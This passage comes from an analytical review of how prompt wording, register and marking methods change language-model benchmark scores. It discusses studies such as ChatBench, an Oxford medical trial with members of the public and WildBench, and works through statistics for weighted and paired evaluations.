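The gradient $\nabla_h\log\pi$ describes how the log probability responds to small changes in the vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so approximately

$$\big|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big|\le\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|.$$

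Liu and Chu found that the distance between prompts with the same meaning, $\|\Delta h\|$, grew from almost zero in the first layers of Llama 3.2 3B to about 70 in the last ones. If the final distance were close to zero, the answers would have to be nearly the same. Liu and Chu contrast this growth with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

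An upper limit on the change does not explain why a change occurs. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 70 apart, the limit is 3.5, so the probability of the right answer could change by a factor of up to $e^{3.5}\approx33$. It could also stay the same, if the two vectors differ only in a direction that does not affect the answer. The Taylor approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may well be too large.

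The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. The researchers scaled each of the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they did not do this for the language model. Vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if the angle between them stays the same.

Liu and Chu found that forcing the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to the prompt. This confirms that wording affects the output through the internal difference, as swapping internal numbers did for hedged and direct requests, but it does not explain why the vectors still differ after training. Liu and Chu also found that, within each of four model families, models with a higher limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This second finding is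 weak evidence because each family had only two or three models, and a line can always be fitted perfectly through two points.

When they altered one to three words of a prompt, typing errors moved the vector furthest, followed by errors in spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. In Brittlebench, too, typing errors generally lowered models' scores more than paraphrases did.

In a comparison of 12 ways of phrasing the instructions around a question, the choice of instructions accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the choice of question did in nine of eleven models. This does not mean that instructions matter more than questions for accuracy, because raw scores can all rise or fall together without changing which answer scores highest. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Still, the wording of the instructions could badly affect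 a test that reads its results directly from token scores.

### When the test causes the change

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats, such as options labelled with numbers instead of letters. They marked the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without having it write an answer. In the other method, the model writes an answer and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether it matches the reference answer.

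On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with the traditional method and 0.5 percentage points with the judge.

The researchers also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If model $k$ moves $d_k$ places between two templates, the correlation for $K$ models is

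$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(d_1^2+\dots+d_K^2)}{K^3-K}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, and with four models it is 0.8 if two neighbours change places. The table gives averages over all pairs of templates. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank agreement, traditional marking | Rank agreement, model judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
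|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

An average of 0.92 results if 60% of template pairs agree completely on the ranking and the other 40% differ by one swap of neighbours. With the traditional method, the ranking on ARC-Challenge depended heavily on the choice of template, but rankings on MATH were already stable because its scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same expression. A test can therefore be reliable without a model judge, as long as its rules accept every correct answer.

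The judge marked written answers rather than the original multiple-choice answers, so the experiment changed both how the model answered and how its answers were marked. Because both are part of the test's procedure, the conclusion that the procedure exaggerated the instability on ARC-Challenge still holds.

On GPQA, Gemma-2's answers to 24 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. People marked these answers, so rigid automatic scoring cannot explain the changes. The average score stayed steady only because gains and losses cancelled out. Hua and colleagues interpret the human marks as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is fair for ARC-Challenge but hard to accept for GPQA. Even when the judge did the scoring, the four models' rankings on GPQA agreed only moderately across templates.

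The study explains why a new instruction or answer format can greatly lower a score, but its main limitation for the question of register is that every template left the question itself in exam prose. It did not test what happens when a user asks the same thing casually. Rigid marking should matter less when only the question becomes casual, because the required form of the answer stays the same. It could still matter if casual questions lead to more casual answers, or to answers that use the user's words instead of the benchmark's, as may have happened with CoQA in the persona experiment.

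Researchers could settle such cases by marking answers for meaning. The judge, or preferably a person, would see the original question, the stored answer and the model's answers to both wordings, without knowing which answer came from which wording. Any remaining drop in score would then reflect worse answers. The researchers would also need to check that people could answer the reworded questions, in case the rewording had removed necessary information. None of the studies of personas, dialect or typing errors discussed so far has done both.

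### Does mastering a task remove the problem?

On this evidence, Gemma-2 was steady on school science but not on graduate science. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) propose as a general rule that models become consistent on a task once they master it. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, to GPQA. They asked each question in 24 ways, with changes such as paraphrases, different worked examples, random strings of characters and different amounts of randomness in the model's output. They called a model consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed, whether right or wrong.

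Across combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The researchers conclude that measuring robustness separately may deserve less effort, since robustness will improve along with performance.

Accuracy and consistency are related partly because of how they are defined. If each question has one right answer, a model that answers a question inconsistently must get at least one of its 24 versions wrong. With an average accuracy of $a$ over all versions, the share of inconsistent questions is therefore at most $24(1-a)$. Consistency must be at least 76% when accuracy is 99%, and it must be 100% when accuracy is 100%. The link is looser at lower accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong, though only by giving the same wrong answer to all 24 versions.

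High accuracy brings some consistency by itself, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline in which a model has the same chance, $a$, of answering any version of any question correctly. The chance of getting all 24 versions right is then $a^{24}$, which is about 38% for an accuracy of 96% and close to zero for accuracies below 80%. On IMDB, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, and the models' actual consistency was between 81% and 94%.

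But this baseline is too easy to beat, because it spreads errors evenly over the questions. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and has a 92% chance on each version of the rest, whatever the wording. Its accuracy is still 96%, but the share of questions it gets right in all 24 versions is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+0.92^{24}\big)\approx57\%.$$

The model beats the 38% baseline only because it finds some questions harder than others, which is true of almost any test. If the chance of success on question $i$ is $p_i$, and $a$ is the average of the $p_i$, then the average of $p_i^{24}$ is never below $a^{24}$, because $x^{24}$ is convex. A fairer baseline would come from running each question 24 times with the same wording. Any further inconsistency across the 24 different versions would then be due to the changes in wording.

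Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Much of the 92.4% probably comes from the contrast between easy and hard datasets, which does not help someone choosing between two models for one task.

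The rule is still a sensible first guess for saturated tasks, where models already score close to 100%. If a model almost never fails across many wordings, wording can cause few failures. But a score close to 100% on exam prose alone does not show how the model does on other wordings, and none of the 24 versions tested here used a dialect or the style of a hurried message.

A small loss in points can also mean a large increase in errors. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o4-mini lost 2.2 points on average in the rule-generated dialect versions, but its share of wrong answers rose from 3.6% to 5.8%. If the difference is due to wording, dialect speakers would get about 60% more wrong answers on a task the model appears to have mastered.

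## Studies in which people use the model themselves

Tests that reword benchmark questions still don't require a user to decide what to tell the model, interpret its reply or ask again. In a few experiments, people use a chatbot to complete tasks with known answers, so researchers can still count the mistakes. The task stays fixed, while the other three sources of difference (information, wording and the continued exchange) change together. The score also means something different, because it depends on the person's final answer.

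### Exam questions answered with a chatbot

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested people on 396 MMLU questions: 228 on mathematics at three levels, 84 on physics and 84 on moral judgement. The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants had to try each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, while the others used it straight away. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The published data contain 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilots, but the researchers based their analysis on the main study, for which they recruited 650 people.

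Participants could write to the chatbot however they liked, but the page stopped them from copying the question. Chang and colleagues reason that people with a question of their own usually have no text to copy. The restriction probably makes rewording more common than it would be among, for example, students with their homework on the screen.

The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. In one version, the model could reply only with the letter of an option, as many leaderboards require. In the other, it received the question and options without instructions and could answer freely. GPT-4o then picked out its final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column covers people who went straight to the chatbot.

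| Subject | Model | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free answer | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| | Llama | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| | Llama | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| | Llama | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
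| | Llama | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| | Llama | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

Whether a benchmark overestimates or underestimates how well people do with a model depends on the test format. On high-school maths, people using GPT-4o scored 70%, while GPT-4o alone scored 49% on the letter-only test and 85% on the free-answer test. Across the ten comparisons, the letter-only score differed from the score of people using the model by 21 points on average, and the free-answer score differed by 10.

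In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone, except on moral scenarios, where they scored 23 points higher than Llama alone. That higher score cannot be attributed to Llama's help, because people scored 79% without Llama and 72% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o scored 85% alone and 75% with users, while Llama scored 61% alone and 67% with users. GPT-4o's lead of about 25 points shrank to 9, or to 5 among people who had tried each question first. The free-answer test therefore ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how much a user would gain by choosing the better one.

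Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The researchers assigned people to the two models at random, so both groups should score nearly the same when answering alone, but their scores differ by 12 points in college maths, which had only 38 questions.

The model-alone score also predicted the joint score poorly on individual questions. It had a correlation of about 0.45 with the joint score and so explained about a fifth of the variance. Few people answered each question, which added noise, but the researchers calculated that noise alone would have left the correlation at 0.88 or higher. A formula that combined the model-alone score with the accuracy of people working alone reached a correlation of 0.63 for those who went straight to the chatbot.

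### What people typed

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the user's first real message closely rephrases the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. In many others, users asked a related but different question or left out something essential.

For example, one exam question asks which of the numbers 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Suppose a user types only "what rounds to 500". A sensible reply gives the range from 450 to 549, which is correct but leaves the user to notice that 559 lies outside it.

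To find out where users' errors came from, the researchers picked questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 runs alone. They then looked at the conversations in which a person nevertheless gave a wrong answer:

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
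| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

Most of these users never saw the right answer. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the failed Llama ones, the user's first message was not a close rephrasing of the question. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the change of prompt caused most of the errors, but they do not report how common such messages were in successful conversations. Up to 66% of all conversations may have begun this way, so the failed ones may not have been unusual in this respect.

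Talking to the model helped more often than it hurt. When people first tried a question alone, 54% of their wrong answers became right after they talked to the model, and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Users also correctly answered some questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those successful conversations, the model gave the correct answer at some point, and in about a tenth it did so only after first giving a wrong or unclear answer.

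### A medical trial with members of the public

The participants in ChatBench had the full question in front of them, already in exam form. A patient has to work out what is worth mentioning. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to that situation with a randomized trial of 1,298 UK adults, run from Oxford between August and October 2024. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.)

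Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. Each scenario addressed the participant as the patient and mixed the symptoms with irrelevant details about daily life and medical history. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they based it on.

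One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
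|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care just as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

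The models' ranking also changed between stages. Command R+ did worst when tested alone, but relevant conditions came up most often in its chats, and its users then named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error are wide, about 6 points for the chats, so the differences among the three models at those later stages may be due to chance.

### Where the right answers were lost

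Averaged over the models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of the answers the models gave alone, in about 69% of the chats and in at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. The total drop was at least 60 points. About 26 points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the chat, and the other 34 or more because the final answer omitted one that had come up. The 34-point figure is slightly too low if some participants named a relevant condition that the chat had not mentioned.

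The models' advice was mixed, so this later loss may not mean that people ignored good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the lists, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring also favoured long lists because one relevant condition was enough, which gave a model that listed many conditions an advantage over a person who wrote down one.

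The best evidence on whether missing information caused the earlier loss comes from 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked facts needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and nine did not. Nine out of 30 is close to the 31% of all chats in which no relevant condition came up, so missing facts could explain nearly all of the 26-point loss. But the article does not report whether these nine chats were among those that failed, and with so few transcripts the true share could be from about 15% to nearly 50%. One participant withheld information on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

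The transcripts only hint at how wording affects the model's replies. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The small difference in phrasing may have caused this, but models can also answer the same message differently on different runs, and Bean and colleagues do not report resending the two messages. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limit the reply even if the English is perfect.

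Neither experiment therefore measures how many errors came from wording alone. In the Oxford trial, wording can account for at most 26 of the 60 points, unless it also affected how clearly the model presented the right answer or how many wrong suggestions came with it. In ChatBench, wording can account for at most 64% of the failed GPT-4o conversations and 77% of the failed Llama conversations. Those limits also include errors that came from missing information, from chance, and from many users asking for something other than a final answer.

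### What an arm with cleaned-up wording would add

An additional group of participants could help isolate the effect of wording. They would chat as usual, but an editor would put each message into standard English before it reached the model, without adding or removing facts. Participants would see only the model's replies. If they gave more right answers than people whose messages went through unedited, the difference would be the effect of wording on participants' accuracy. In a further group, the editor would also fill in missing facts from the scenario, and any additional improvement would show the effect of incomplete information.

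Suppose a relevant condition came up in 69% of ordinary chats, 72% of chats with edited messages and 90% of chats with edited and completed messages. Wording would then account for 3 points of the gap to the model's 95%, and missing information for 18. The remaining 5 points would have other causes, such as the question the person chose to ask.

In the first of these groups, the editor would have to work without seeing the scenario, or they might add facts from it to the messages. Careless editing can also lower a model's accuracy, as Zhang and Yu found with rewritten messages. A finding of no difference would therefore be convincing only if someone had checked that the edited messages kept everything in the originals.

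Both teams have published their conversations, so researchers could run part of this test without new participants. They could send the opening messages to a model many times as typed, after editing, and after both editing and completion. This method does not work for later messages, which respond to the model's earlier replies, and it cannot show what people would do with the replies.

In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, medical students had to give GPT-4o a standard prompt and the full case, and had to enter it again if they left anything out. This came close to testing users who send complete messages, and the students' diagnoses improved. But the procedure standardized both the wording and the information, so the trial can't separate their effects. Medical students are also better than most patients at judging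 a list of possible diagnoses, so the result may not apply to patients.

### Simulated users

Human participants are expensive, so both teams tried replacing them with a language model. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an exam question and had it simulate a user, writing to the chatbot until it could choose an answer. They then trained this simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table compares the simulator's results with real users' accuracy on each question.

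| Method of prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Before training, the simulator distinguished hard questions from easy ones less well than pasting each question into the model did. It rarely made human mistakes, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. Training corrected much of this and brought the simulator's opening messages closer to real ones. For Llama, though, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly better than that of the free-answer test, which needs no simulator. The test questions came from the same five subjects as the training questions and were used with the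 same chatbots, so the experiment does not show whether the simulator would work for a new subject or a new model.

The simulated patients in the Oxford trial had no such training. GPT-4o was instructed to play people without medical knowledge, use simple language and keep messages short. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real participants did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Across scenarios, their scores for choosing the level of care were weakly related to real participants' scores. Their scores for naming conditions showed no relationship, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule one out.

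These simulated patients also used everyday language, so their success suggests that lay vocabulary was not the main obstacle for real participants. This evidence is weak because models simulating users tend to write more tidily than people do.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while participants using it scored below 20%. The exam questions already contain the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes this its central objection to medical benchmarks, because they skip the stage at which a person turns a vague worry into a problem they can describe.

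### Trials with newer models and interfaces

The models in both experiments date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. A better model might ask for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the loss from incomplete messages. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for context over the standard version, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

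A trial in Lahore is testing that step directly. The registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes 220 participants, with recruitment from July 2026. The trial compares ordinary GPT-4o with a GPT-4o interface that must ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything and must then list the possible conditions with their likelihoods. The design addresses both losses in the Oxford trial, but it uses the same model, which is now old, and makes two changes at once.

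A larger trial in China compared DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models with search engines. Syfrah (2025), a site with details of registered trials, lists the trial as completed in July 2025 with an enrolment of 6,360, but gives no results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compares an exam format with patient-style messages, but has no human participants. None of this work shows how much of the Oxford gap would remain with a current model.

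### The same prompt in a logged-in account

The chatbots in the experiments above had no information about their users, but many real chatbots draw on a user's past activity. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), researchers at Stanford and Cornell Tech, tested whether this changes a chatbot's answers to identically worded prompts.

One study asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the replies into a survey. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developers' APIs, with no account or history. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, two were MMLU questions about medicine and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement.

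Answers varied more in people's own accounts than without an account. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the replies without an account and 35% of those from users' accounts. On one of the medical questions, the accounts produced all four possible answers. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen four benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the results cannot show how much a whole benchmark score would change.

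The apps may also differ from the programming interface in ways unrelated to the user, such as built-in instructions or tools. The article reports no test with new accounts in the same apps. Such a test would separate the effect of the app from that of personal history.

To estimate how personalisation affects a full score, Wang and colleagues gave the models 514 MMLU questions together with either a chat history from WildChat or a short user profile. Scores varied across ten simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on one leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the rankings. But they kept the other models at their published scores, as Truong and colleagues did in their simulated leaderboard.

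They also found that for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with a chat history that had not appeared in ten runs without one. Some of these new answers are due to chance. If a model gives a particular answer in one run out of ten, the probability that it is absent from the first ten runs and present in the next ten is

$$0.9^{10}\,(1-0.9^{10})\approx0.23.$$

Ten more runs without any history would have provided the right baseline. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, because all its scores for some kinds of simulated user were below its lowest score without one.

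The register of the prompts cannot explain these differences, because every prompt was identical. Register could still have an indirect effect through the chat history, which preserves the user's own way of writing. A person who usually writes casually might get a different answer even to a question pasted in standard English. Testing this would require histories with the same content in different registers, but the WildChat histories differed in both content and register.

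## How to estimate performance for a given population of users

An organisation that knows roughly how its users write can test a model in each of their registers and combine the scores. Let $w_r$ be register $r$'s share of use and $s_r(m)$ the average score of model $m$ in that register. The estimate for the whole population is

$$\hat U(m)=\sum_r w_r\,s_r(m),\qquad \sum_r w_r=1.$$

The same sum works for dialects, or for combinations of dialect and register, as long as the categories don't overlap.

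An estimate based on users' own requests reflects their tasks, their wording and the details they leave out, whereas one based on reworded benchmark questions reflects only their wording. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) uses the same formula with kinds of task in place of registers. It weights a model's success rate on each kind of task by that kind's share of recorded sessions with OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out work on a user's computer. An organisation with enough data could weight every combination of task and register.

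To estimate each register's share, someone has to label a random sample of messages by register. With 400 messages, the standard error for a register with a 5% share is about one percentage point. Small errors in the shares have little effect on the performance estimate. Moving a share $\delta$ from one register to another changes the estimate by $\delta$ times the difference between their scores, so an error of five percentage points between registers that score 86 and 58 changes it by 1.4 points. The choice between counting messages and counting people matters more, since a few heavy users may send most of the messages.

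### An invented example

Suppose a city council is choosing between two models to answer questions about housing benefit. Of the messages it receives, 30% are in standard English, 65% are casual, and 5% come from people who find typing difficult and dictate to their phones. The dictated messages have no punctuation and include false starts such as "in april no sorry march".

| Register | Share of messages | Model A | Model B |
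|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 90 | 87 |
| Casual | 65% | 80 | 86 |
| Dictated | 5% | 78 | 58 |
| Weighted estimate | | 82.9 | 84.9 |

For Model A, the estimate is $0.30\times90+0.65\times80+0.05\times78=82.9$. Model A scores three points higher than Model B on a standard benchmark but two points lower on the council's own mix of messages, so Model B would make 200 fewer mistakes in 10,000 messages.

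People who dictate would get a wrong answer 42% of the time from Model B and 22% of the time from Model A. This difference is hard to see in the average because they send so few messages. B's 20-point deficit on dictated messages lowers its overall estimate by only one point relative to A's. If the share of standard messages stayed at 30%, dictated messages would have to reach about 13% of the total for A to have the better average.

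### When to report the average and when the worst group

The average is the right figure for predicting the total number of mistakes, for example to plan how many staff are needed to correct them. It is also reasonable when the same people use several registers, because each person then gets both the better and the worse performance.

The lowest score in any register matters more when the same people use that register every time, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when a service has a duty to everyone who contacts it. All of these could apply to housing benefit. The council should therefore see both figures, particularly since they favour different models. It could also set a minimum, such as 70 in every register, and choose the model with the best average among those that meet it, which is Model A.

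Small groups need more test items than their share of use would give them. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 50 dictated ones, and Model B's score of 58 on those would have a standard error of 7 points. The council should test several hundred dictated messages but still give them a weight of 5% in the average. Lv and colleagues similarly set a minimum number of items for rare kinds of task in their benchmark.

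The lowest of several measured scores also tends to fall below the true score for that group. Suppose a model's true score is 80 in each of five registers, and the council tests 100 separate items in each. The standard error is then 4 points, and the lowest of the five results will average about 75. The council can avoid this bias by deciding before the test which group it is worried about, or by using half of the items to find the worst group and the other half to measure its score.

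### Testing every item in both wordings

To measure a register gap precisely, researchers should give the model the same items in both wordings. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in standard English and again in casual English. It gets 60 right only in the standard version and 30 right only in the casual version, and its score is the same on each of the other 910.

Let $d_i$ be the mark on the standard version of item $i$ minus the mark on the casual version. It equals 1 for the 60 lost items, $-1$ for the 30 gained and 0 for the rest. The average is the drop in score:

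$$\bar d=\frac{60-30}{1000}=0.03.$$

Since $d_i^2$ is 1 for all 90 items whose mark changed, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\frac{60+30}{1000}-0.03^2=0.0891,$$

and the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0891}{1000}}\approx0.0094.$$

The drop is therefore 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.94 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

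Now suppose the researchers had used 1,000 questions for the standard test and a different 1,000 for the casual test, and the model had scored 80% and 77%. The drop is again 3 points, but its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.77\times0.23}{1000}}\approx0.018,$$

or 1.8 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. To match the precision of the paired test, they would need about 3,800 questions in each wording.

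Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the other. With $s$ and $p$ for the marks in the two wordings,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s-p)=\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(p)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,p),$$

so the more closely the marks agree, the smaller the variance of their difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model in two wordings. To test whether wording changes the gap between two models, researchers can calculate $d_i$ for each model and analyse the difference between the two values.

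Several rewrites of one question are not independent questions. If a study has 1,000 questions with five casual versions each, the simplest solution is to average the five results for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason. Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

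Some of the 90 changed marks may be due to chance rather than wording. At the rate Hu and colleagues found, chance alone would flip about 75 marks in 1,000. These flips go in both directions and tend to cancel in the average, but they make the estimate less precise. Running each version several times and averaging the marks reduces this noise. In a theoretical example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs reduce the variance of a score by a third and four runs reduce it by half. Further runs cannot reduce it by more than two thirds in total, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting instead, since that changes the behaviour under test.

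Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing and averaging runs improve comparisons between models on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. For typical models with about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points. Pairing lowers the detectable difference to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

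### Five sources of varied text

Researchers can obtain text in users' registers in five main ways. The ratings below are judgements based on the studies described so far.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by a model | Low | Uncertain, often too tidy or stereotyped | Fairly good, but details can disappear |
| Rewrites by rules | Low once the rules exist | Limited to features that someone has recorded | Very good, with a record of each change |
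| Paid human rewriting | High | Good if the writers use the register themselves | Good with checks, though writers may change more than the style |
| Prompts harvested from logs | Low to collect, high to mark | Highest, but only for the people in the logs | Poor, because task and wording vary together |
| User simulators | Low after training | Better after training on real conversations | Moderate, because each conversation develops differently |

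Only the three kinds of rewriting provide the same task in two wordings, so they are the natural way to measure a register gap. Harvested prompts provide the share of each register and show what a rewrite should look like. Simulators are useful when the conversation itself matters, as the trained simulator in ChatBench showed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with a simulator based on real conversations did better than those trained with role-playing models, which also supports using human data. However, that study tested simulators as training partners, not as predictors of users' results.

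A small set of human rewrites can correct some of the errors in a larger, cheaper set written by a model. Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 questions and the score falls by 5 points. Paid writers then rewrite 200 of the same questions. On those 200, the score falls by 6 points with the model's versions and 4 points with the writers'. The model's versions overstate the loss by about 2 points, so the corrected estimate is $5-2=3$ points. The final margin of error must include the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on only 200 questions.

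### WildBench

The best-known benchmark of harvested prompts is WildBench, whose 1,024 tasks come from real conversations with chatbots. To build it, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, started with about a million conversations from WildChat. They removed:

- requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000
- conversations of more than five turns
- everything that was not in English
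- toxic conversations and near-duplicates
- all but the last conversation from each device.

Three models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers discarded any that all three rated easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest so that the mix of task categories resembled WildChat's, and human reviewers removed nonsensical requests.

These filters help separate strong models from weak ones, but they make WildBench a poor sample of users. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) adds that over 70% of the tasks have a single turn, whereas people often explain what they want through follow-up messages.

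The tasks have no stored answers, so a model judge marks each reply with the help of a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. For a request for a poetic essay on the G20 summit, the checklist asks, among other things, whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and includes references to ancient Indian history. Two models drafted the checklists and people reviewed them. The benchmark has two scores:

- WB-Score is based on a mark from 1 to 10 for each reply. The researchers subtract 5 and double the result, so that a borderline reply scores zero.
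- WB-Reward compares each reply with those of three other models. A reply earns 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with the same numbers negative for worse replies. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning reply is much longer, because model judges tend to favour length.

Lin and colleagues checked WildBench's results against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies. Among the six best models they could compare, WB-Reward had a correlation of 0.98 with ratings based on those votes. Six models is a very small sample, and the researchers had chosen the length rule partly because it gave the best correlation. The ratings also came from Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts, so the agreement supports WildBench's ranking of models on difficult requests but does not validate the scores themselves for ordinary users.

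WildBench also cannot measure a register gap, because each request has only one wording. To measure one, researchers could add a standard English version of every request and score both sets of replies with the same checklists. The extra scoring would be cheap, since a full set of WB-Scores for one model cost about $5 at the time.

### Newer collections of real requests

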